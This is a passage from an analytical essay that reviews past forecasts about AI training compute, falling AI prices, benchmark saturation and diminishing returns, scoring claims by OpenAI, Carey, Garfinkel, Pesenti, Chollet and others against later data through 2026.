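That multiplication is too simple, because some improvements give substantial gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. It might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If companies had kept compute at its 2020 level, they would have missed much of the gain from such improvements.

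Buyers care about the price of a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

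Prices fell fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after a new level of performance appeared. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it. They have detailed data for three years and coarser evidence back to November 2021, so the estimate leaves out the first year after GPT-3. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may reflect investor subsidy rather than better technology.

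Cheaper chips explain only a little of the decline. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times faster than the price of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. A sixth of ln 13 (2.56) is 0.43, and e^0.43 is about 1.5, so a given amount of computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If compute per run grows 4.2-fold a year, the cost of the largest runs then grows about 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the trend in the cost table.

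Other studies find a slower decline in AI prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices per token (a word or a piece of one) for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, prices fell by only about 10% a year (0.10 log points). After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by about half each year (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use so many more tokens.

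These results differ mainly because Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, while Zhu describes the market as a whole, where the newer models reason for longer. Both estimates are uncertain. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price decline shifted by 0.49 log points. The verdict on a forecast about cost will often depend on whether the forecaster meant the price of an old ability or the price of having a current model do a job.

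### What the models could do

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models came to score near the maximum on most of those that existed in 2020. The table tracks four abilities from GPT-3 onward. The coding and mathematics tests, and GPT-3's scores on them, date from 2021.

| Ability | GPT-3 | Best models by the end of 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Above 90% | MMLU saturated; scores on the harder GPQA also near the maximum |
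| Coding | 0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises | Above 90% | Working attacks on a major web browser, built without human help |
| Mathematics | About 5% on MATH, a set of school competition problems | Above 90% | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI |
| Length of software task | About 9 seconds | About 40 minutes | Often a day or more |

Task length means the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated the first two values, which are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time. The value for 2026 is a looser description of the task length the best models often manage. Taken at face value, the change from 9 seconds to an eight-hour working day is a factor of 3,200, or a doubling roughly every six and a half months.

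The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also spread quickly through ordinary mathematical work, which matters because one proof could be an exception. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Some of that rise may reflect a greater willingness to admit using it.

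In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the controlled test that produced the browser attacks. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, analysed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and found ways to exploit the flaws they repaired. It succeeded against six versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Benchmark scores kept leveling off while abilities grew. In *The Declining Cost of Intelligence*, Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti collected GPQA results for 209 models released between 2023 and April 2026. Scores rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the best models were close to the maximum by the end. Scores on a new test can rise and level off much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the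 Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting.

One way round this problem is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Small differences on this index mean little, since Epoch recalculates it as results come in. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had 164 points in Lee's comparison and 166 in October. Epoch also changed its statistical method in November, so part of the eight-point rise may come from that change.

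Epoch AI gave six of the high-scoring models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In a second round in November, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, according to its *Our latest work*. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, but the result is evidence against reading the index as a measure of how close AI is to doing a whole job.

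### The slowdown in pre-training

The strongest evidence of diminishing returns comes from late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Around the same time, The Information reported on OpenAI's upcoming model, Orion. Employees said it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than earlier models at coding. Some blamed a shortage of good text, and said training on text written by older models made Orion too similar to them. The Obsolete Newsletter, which collected these reports, pointed out that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals and so had an interest in saying that scale mattered less.

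OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

These events are consistent with either a broken or an intact scaling law. GPT-4 took 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. With the exponent of 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 fit, that lowers the loss by 1 − 67^(−0.05), or 19%. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took only three times as much compute as GPT-4, which would lower the loss by about 5%. Even if the true multiple was ten, the reduction would be 11%. A smaller increase in compute should produce a smaller improvement, so the disappointment alone does not show that the scaling law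 had broken. However, Epoch based its compute estimate for GPT-4.5 on the model's benchmark scores. If GPT-4.5 scored lower than other models would have with the same compute, this method would underestimate its compute and hide the poor return.

Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. The run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Reasoning methods offered similar gains for much less money at the time, so a pause in pre-training made commercial sense whether or not returns had worsened.

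Grok 4's performance is harder to explain by a shortage of chips. It used more compute than any other known model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without its competitors' better algorithms. If so, spending on compute without comparable progress in methods had become a poor investment by 2025.

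You expected no run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. By December 2025 the largest data centre could perform more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4 each month (Lee 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That is more than 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough for a run of 10^27 in about ten weeks. Nine months later, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known. So by 2026 at least one company could probably have trained a much larger model, and either chose to use its chips for something else or kept the run secret.

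### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, whether or not the text is correct. Reinforcement learning trains it on results instead. Developers start with a pre-trained model and give it problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its working. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each reward with the average for the group:

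A_i = r_i − (average of r)

Training adjusts the weights to make every word of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so A_i is +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a dead end, even if nobody wrote examples for it to copy.

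When all eight attempts fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all eight fail 99% of the time, because 0.999^8 is 0.992. If the chance is 1 in 10, all eight fail 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better on a model that pre-training has already made fairly capable. It also gets less information from each word than pre-training does, because pre-training has a right answer for every next word, while a single reward in reinforcement learning may cover thousands of words. It works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answer.

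Inference compute is the arithmetic a trained model performs when it answers. A standard network needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of 100 tokens takes 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer take 100 times as much. The extra text helps because the amount of calculation per token is fixed, and the model can spread a hard problem over many steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

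A model can also make several separate attempts. If each has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 36% with two attempts and 89% with ten. Each additional attempt adds less than the last, and someone still has to recognise the right answer. These figures hold only if attempts fail independently, and a real model often repeats the same mistake.

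OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made the combination of the two methods widely known. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on a hard test rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both for training and for answering. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that equal gains therefore required ever larger amounts of compute, and that OpenAI left the absolute amounts off the chart. Still, a little more compute for answering could replace a very large increase in compute for training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

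Reasoning also changed who pays. A company pays for training once, but for inference every time someone uses the model. OpenAI charged six times as much per token for the preview of o1 as for its standard model, GPT-4o, and o1 also used more tokens. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens has since grown about tenfold a year, while supply has grown three- to fourfold. Suppliers responded by building systems suited to inference. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) calculates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

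The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap partly because companies had spent little on it before. In 2025 Epoch's researchers warned that this spending could not keep growing at the same pace for much more than a year, since it was approaching the cost of pre-training. The record scores of November 2026 show no sign of a slowdown yet.

### The four kinds of return

| Kind of return | What happened by December 2026 |
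|---|---|
| Loss per unit of compute | It diminished, as the power law implies. Larger pre-training runs in 2024 and 2025 also brought smaller practical gains than their developers had hoped for. Companies have not published the loss figures for these runs that would show whether the fitted curve still held. |
| Benchmark scores | They flattened on one test after another as models approached the maximum, and rose quickly on newer and harder tests. |
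| Usefulness per dollar | It rose strongly for any fixed level of performance, whose price fell about 13-fold a year by the estimate of Roodman and Bye. The price of a completed task stopped falling in the data of Zhu. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic still grew fiftyfold between early 2024 and August 2026. |
| Progress towards general intelligence | No agreed measure exists. Models became far more capable in many fields, including research mathematics, but none met the standard of Epoch AI for its own employees' work. |

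## Forecasts that training would become too expensive

Most forecasts about the cost of deep learning drew on *AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year, while chip prices were falling much more slowly. Over the next two years, an OpenAI executive told Congress that this growth would continue, and one researcher calculated when it would become unaffordable. Another researcher argued that progress would soon slow, and Facebook's head of AI said the field was going to hit a wall. The tenfold annual growth ended sooner than any of them expected, but progress continued.

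### How OpenAI estimated the trend

Few papers of the period reported training compute, so OpenAI estimated it. When a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the arithmetic operations, as in the digit reader example. For the 152-layer image network of 2015, OpenAI used a figure of 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, which is 22.8 billion FLOP. Multiplying by 3 to include the corrections, by 1.2 million pictures and by 128 passes gives about 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

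Where the details were missing, they started from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

They usually assumed that GPUs achieved a third of their peak speed. At that rate, training AlexNet for about five and a half days on two chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second, took 0.0057 petaflop/s-days. Counting the arithmetic operations gives 0.0054. The two methods agreed less closely for a project in which a program searched for good network designs, where the estimates were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days.

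OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend this steep. Growth of 300,000 times is about 18 doublings, and an error of a factor of three at one end would change that count by only 1.6.

Most of the growth in training compute came from researchers using more chips at once and paying for them, though chips were also getting faster. Before 2014, most of the results in the analysis used one to eight GPUs. By 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and new methods then let researchers spread a run over many more. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit this growth, but the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their AI chips to run finished models, and could reassign some to training. OpenAI therefore thought it would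 be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and that with enough economic incentive it could last several more years.

### Four readings of the same data

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, went further in oral testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2018. He said OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years with proven hardware. He compared it to a phone battery that had gone from lasting a day to lasting 800 years, and that five years later would last 100 million years. That further 125,000-fold increase is close to what doubling every 3.5 months, OpenAI's figure at the time, would produce. From this he argued that nobody could confidently rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable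 work. In the more careful written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he also expected the trend to continue, but applied the five-year period only to "substantial increases in compute each year".

Two weeks later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for it. Compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one used the long-run trend or the recent one. The cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at the time, had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. For a private ceiling, Carey took the entire research budget of Amazon or Google, about $20 billion a year. For a government ceiling, Carey took 1% of American GDP, about $200 billion, which was roughly the peak share spent on the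 Manhattan Project. The time left is then

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise in cost

| Ceiling | Multiple of $10 million | Carey's result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (private) | 2,000 | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| $200 billion (government) | 20,000 | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with new chips that make computing 1,000 times cheaper | 20 million | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

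Carey's calculation needs a small correction. Compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1/0.97 = 1.03 tenfold increases a year, and falling prices offset between 1/12 and 1/4 of a tenfold increase each year. Carey subtracted these fractions from 0.97 instead of 1.03. With the correction, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Each limit arrives a few months earlier, but this does not change the conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy began to grow about tenfold a year. Carey called Brockman's forecast bold because private companies would have dropped out before the five years were over.

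Carey did not expect AI to stall. In the same post, Carey noted that a few more years of the trend would provide enough compute to simulate a human brain for 18 years, using a middling estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second for the brain. That would take about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same numbers in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post whose surviving text dates from February 2019. He argued that OpenAI's data could just as easily be a reason to expect very capable systems later, although he noted that most people took it as a reason to expect them sooner. If compute had grown faster than people thought, then each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. On this reading, barring major changes, people should expect progress to slow "pretty soon" and should expect to be underwhelmed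 by how far AI had come by then.

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, said at a conference in July 2019 that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He still saw gains from more compute and expected its use to keep growing, but more slowly than tenfold a year. By December he sounded more pessimistic. He told Will Knight of *WIRED* that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might now be in seven figures, but would not reach nine or ten: "it's not possible, nobody can afford that." He said that the field would hit a wall at some point, and that in many ways it already had. In the same answer, he granted that deep learning tends to work better, and on broader tasks, when scaled up.

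### The largest runs after 2017

OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Brockman's five years ended 5.7 years later, in June 2023. If training compute had grown tenfold each year until then, it would have increased by a factor of 10^5.7, or about 500,000, to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1/3,800 as much. A more lenient test uses the 125,000-fold increase from the battery comparison, which would bring AlphaGo Zero's compute to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, still about 950 times more than GPT-4's.

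A run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP would have cost between $230 billion and $420 billion at the chip prices used in the earlier estimate for GPT-4. That is above even Carey's ceiling for the American government, so Carey's objection to Brockman was sound.

| Period | Growth in the largest run | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 300,000 times | 5.1 | 12-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 2 times | 2.6 | 1.3-fold |
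| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,600 times | 5.1 | 4.2-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 3,100 times | 7.7 | 2.8-fold |

By these figures, the trend had stopped before OpenAI published it. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (early 2021), Alex Lyzhov added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that compute had doubled less than once in almost three years.

The spending ceilings that Carey had calculated were not what held companies back between 2017 and 2020, because companies were spending hundreds of times less than the $20 billion that Carey thought a large one could manage. Outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero's final run at $35 million at public cloud prices, though Carey thought Google's own cost was nearer $3 million. GPT-3's final run was estimated at about $4.6 million.

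### How the AlphaGo systems distorted the trend

OpenAI had based its trend on only 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute for 123 systems. From 2012 to 2022 compute doubled every 5.7 months, or about 4.3-fold growth a year. Restricting the data to roughly OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. So OpenAI had described the years up to 2017 fairly well, and the difference came mainly from slower growth afterwards.

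Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other, which they preferred, was that big companies started a separate class of very expensive projects in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. Those projects used far more compute than anything else at the time, but their compute then doubled only about every ten months, while compute for ordinary research projects kept doubling every five to six. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI mistook the jump from one group to the other for steady growth. The evidence for two groups is thin, because the researchers picked out the large projects by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

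AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another version from 2017, affected the result more than any other systems. AlphaGo Zero was at the end of the series when OpenAI drew its chart, and a very high point there makes the fitted line steeper. In a series that runs from 2016 to 2022, the same point is near the beginning and makes the line less steep. The two systems thus made growth look faster before 2018 and slower after it. They were also unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that training compute for the ten largest models at any time had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 without the two systems and 3.3-fold with them.

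The amount of compute used to train AlphaGo Zero is now in doubt. A more recent table from Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's estimate. The lower figure would remove eight of the 18 doublings. If it is right, the largest run before 2018 was Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, rather than AlphaGo Zero. Compute for the largest runs would then have grown elevenfold a year from AlexNet to 2016, and 2.9-fold a year from 2016 to GPT-3. With either figure, tenfold annual growth ended before OpenAI's analysis, but growth nearly stopped from 2017 to 2020 only if the higher figure is right.

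Forecasters would have done better with a larger dataset. In data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models overall and 6.9-fold a year for the largest ones. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives a range of 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes GPT-4's training compute.

### Why slower growth in compute did not stall progress

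Garfinkel's argument deserves the most attention, because he turned a point about cost into a forecast about progress. It becomes stronger with numbers. Suppose that progress depends on compute alone and that every tenfold increase brings the same amount of it:

progress per year = a × g

In 2018, someone who assumed that compute followed Moore's law, doubling every 18 months, would have thought it had grown about 12-fold in six years, by Brockman's calculation, which is 1.1 tenfold increases. OpenAI's figure was 300,000-fold, or 5.5 tenfold increases. AI had made the same progress under either figure, so each tenfold increase must have brought only a fifth as much progress as this person believed. If companies then stopped increasing their budgets, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, and progress would fall to a fifth of its old speed.

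This version of the argument does not depend on doubts about neural networks, and it applies even if scaling laws hold perfectly. Garfinkel also asked why AI should be different from the drug industry, where companies had spent exponentially more on research while producing new drugs at a steady rate, and where people treated this as a warning.

Garfinkel himself considered the answer that a certain amount of compute, such as the amount a human brain uses, might be nearly enough to produce a very capable system. Faster growth in compute would then bring that point closer, even if returns had been poor until then. He thought it very hard to make every step of that argument convincing. Even if it worked, he added, OpenAI's data would only bring the date closer, for example from ten years away to five.

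His inference about past returns is valid, but the forecast fails because it assumes that growth in compute would slow sharply once the tenfold annual trend ended. Rising costs show that an unsustainable rate has to fall, but not how far. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of 100,000 at the tenfold annual rate, about ten at the speed of Moore's law, and 1,300 at the 4.2-fold annual rate that followed GPT-3. In the formula, g fell from about 1.1 steps a year before 2018 to 0.6 after 2020, a little over half its former value rather than the fifth that Moore's law would give. Companies could afford this because they kept raising their budgets, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to spending.

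Better methods made up much of the rest. If e is the number of tenfold steps that they are worth each year, then

progress per year = a × (g + e)

Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, so e was about 0.2. In the later estimates for language models, efficiency improved threefold a year, so e was about 0.5. The total falls only from 1.3 steps a year to 1.1, which suggests a slowdown of about a sixth. The comparison is rough because the two estimates of efficiency come from different tasks and some improvements work only at large scale.

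The years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are harder to explain this way, because the record for training compute only doubled. A game-playing program held that record, and language models started far below it, so researchers could scale them up very quickly without setting a record for AI as a whole. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train in June 2018, and GPT-3 took 17,000 times as much two years later. Someone who watched only the record would have missed this growth and should have expected AI to stand still. Garfinkel had noted in a footnote that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and might be a poor guide to future progress if other groups mattered more, but he did not consider that a whole branch of the field might have room to catch up.

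His narrower advice, not to treat OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon, holds up better than his forecast. Learning that past progress had used more compute than expected is not by itself a reason to expect more progress, and the later success of language models doesn't refute that.

### Verdicts

| Forecast | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | Compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. **Partly right** | The trend could well continue for several years. **Wrong** (hedged) |
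| Brockman, June 2018, oral | The same. **Partly right** | The trend will continue for five years. **Wrong** |
| Brockman, June 2018, written | The same. **Partly right** | Compute can increase substantially each year for at least five years. **Partly right** |
| Carey, July 2018 | Costs are rising about tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. **Partly right** | The trend can last at most 3.5 to 10 years. **Right** |
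| Garfinkel, February 2019 | People had overestimated the returns to compute and how long its growth could last. **Right** | Progress will slow "pretty soon". **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Pesenti, July 2019 | Facebook and Google are reaching the most they can afford. **Wrong** | Compute will keep growing and bringing gains, but more slowly than tenfold a year. **Right** |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | Tenfold growth in cost cannot last, and nobody can afford a run costing nine or ten figures. **Partly right** | The field will hit a wall, and in many ways already has. **Wrong** |

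OpenAI's premise is only partly right. The record grew that fast until at least 2016, but the last part of the trend depends on the disputed figure for AlphaGo Zero. Carey's premise has the same problem. The verdict on OpenAI's conclusion is harsh, because OpenAI's advice to start work on safety needed only a reasonable chance of rapid gains. But the advice relied on the trend, so under the rule for hedged claims it counts as a forecast that the trend would probably continue.

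Brockman's written forecast did better than his spoken one because GPT-4 used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a substantial increase. According to OpenAI's figures, though, nearly all of that increase came after 2020 rather than being spread across the years. His remark that nobody could rule out AGI is too vague to score.

Carey's forecast set only an upper limit, which made it safer than the others. The statement about simulating a brain depended on the trend continuing, so I have not scored it. Grok 4's training came close to the 6.6 million petaflop/s-days in 2025, using about 5.8 million. That was seven years after the post, twice as long as the trend implied.

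Garfinkel's "pretty soon" runs until February 2024. By then GPT-3 and GPT-4 had appeared, and none of the abilities tracked earlier had shown a slowdown. The forecast fails despite his proviso about major changes, because rapidly rising budgets were already part of the situation he described.

Pesenti's December forecast was wrong about the $100 million mark. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra probably passed it in December 2023, four years after the interview, and Grok 4 cost several times as much. No known final training run has yet cost $1 billion. Pesenti was right in July that growth would slow, but in December he mistakenly treated the largest budget he could imagine as a limit for everybody. After leaving the company, he said on the Weights & Biases podcast episode *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta* that he was excited by the progress of language models.

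### The same argument in 2022

The argument about cost continued after the trend had ended. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a Georgetown University report with the same title as OpenAI's post, extended the 3.4-month doubling again. It appeared in January 2022, too late to be scored here, but it gives the fullest version of the argument. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. The trend implied a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million. A single run would cost as much as the entire search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the American GDP by June 2026. If the amount of computing per dollar doubled every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

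Lohn and Musser also pointed to two physical limits. The first was the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and that by the end of 2025 the trend would require using all of those chips for three years to train a single model. A tenfold error in the count would delay this by only a year. The second limit was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Engineers had to split them across hundreds of chips, which lost time passing results to one another. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, below the 20,000 that their trend line predicted.

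They were right that the trend would not continue. By March 2023 their trend line had reached about 19 million petaflop/s-days, roughly 80 times what GPT-4 used. They also made a good estimate for GPT-4 more than a year before its release, guessing that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and 7,600 GPUs for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. Later estimates are 243,000 petaflop/s-days and the equivalent of about 6,500 GPUs for a year, which would cost $109 million at the price they assumed.

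Lohn and Musser were less accurate about strategy. They expected future progress to come far more from efficient methods and specialised applications than from massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Efficiency did improve quickly. But the largest run in Epoch AI's table at the time of their report had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 250 times as much three and a half years later. Like Garfinkel, they showed that tenfold annual growth in compute was impossible but underestimated how much growth was still affordable.

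## Forecasts drawn from flattening benchmark curves

Between 2017 and 2020, several forecasters took levelling scores on well-known tests as evidence of diminishing returns. In December 2017 François Chollet remarked that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Piekniewski went further in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) and predicted a collapse. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues calculated what more progress on five tests would cost in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). All three had good reason to think that image recognition was getting harder to improve, but their evidence left out most of the tasks on which deep learning advanced after 2020.

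### Chollet on vision and speech

On ImageNet, Chollet's remark holds up even on the logarithmic scale that led Constantin to correct her review. The winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015. The best system Thompson and colleagues found in July 2020 was Noisy Student, from 2019, with an error of 1.3%. The negative logarithm of the error rose by about 0.51 a year up to 2015 and by about 0.25 a year over the next four years. Progress seems to have slowed by about half, though the comparison is rough because the 2015 winner combined several networks.

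Progress in object detection did not slow down. In the MS COCO test, a system has to find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. The score is out of 100 and is higher when the boxes closely match the ones people drew. A detector built on the 2015 network with shortcut connections scored 34.9. The best score rose to 53.3 by July 2020 and 63.3 by July 2022, so the average gain went from about four points a year before July 2020 to five a year after it.

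There is less evidence for speech. The best word error rate on recorded telephone conversations was 5.5% in the 2020 data and 4.3% in 2022. Chollet's premise is partly right, because it fits the most famous vision test but not another important one.

Chollet's remark contained no forecast. Marcus supplied one by listing him among the leading figures who had begun to imply that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Chollet did have doubts about scale, and in a 2017 essay, quoted in the notes *The limitations of deep learning, and its future*, he wrote that more layers and more data could only "superficially palliate" some of the problems. But that argument was about what networks can represent rather than flattening benchmark scores.

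When top-5 error on ImageNet dropped below 4%, some people announced that computer vision was solved, and Chollet (2016) replied that it certainly was not. By the same reasoning, a flat curve on that test does not mean that the field is finished.

### Piekniewski's signs of an AI winter

Piekniewski, who was developing a rival design for machine vision, published his post in May 2018. He based part of his case on OpenAI's new chart of training compute. The image networks on the chart used at most about 100 times AlexNet's compute, and most of the larger runs were for games. He concluded that the chart, which was supposed to show how well deep learning scales, "indicates the exact opposite".

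The chart could not show that, because it plots compute against time and has no measure of performance. The argument depended on Piekniewski knowing from elsewhere that newer image networks barely beat older ones. Noisy Student later removed almost two-thirds of the errors that remained in 2015, so image recognition had not saturated. But the gain took far more compute. A single 152-layer network took about 10^19 FLOP to train, while Thompson and colleagues' estimates put a system as accurate as Noisy Student at around 10^23, or 10,000 times as much.

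Piekniewski also argued that extra compute helps little without at least ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games could provide it. This was his most specific claim, and it proved wrong within a year. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on ordinary web text, which needed no human labels because the model learned by predicting the next word. In the same post, Piekniewski had proposed that a system should learn by predicting everything it perceives, which is roughly what GPT-2 did with text, but he presented this as a replacement for the current approach.

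His evidence about people was much weaker. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, had gone from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in the first months of 2018, but the 2018 rate was based on only about 38 tweets from one person. Ng's rate had also dropped to 0.32 in 2015, just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then more than doubled, so anyone who treated that earlier drop as a warning sign would have predicted a decline at the wrong time.

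Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and others were meeting government officials in Canada and France. Piekniewski read this as a sign that corporate interest was winding down, though he admitted it was "just the body language". People change jobs for many reasons, so spending is a more direct measure of corporate interest, and it grew enormously over the following years.

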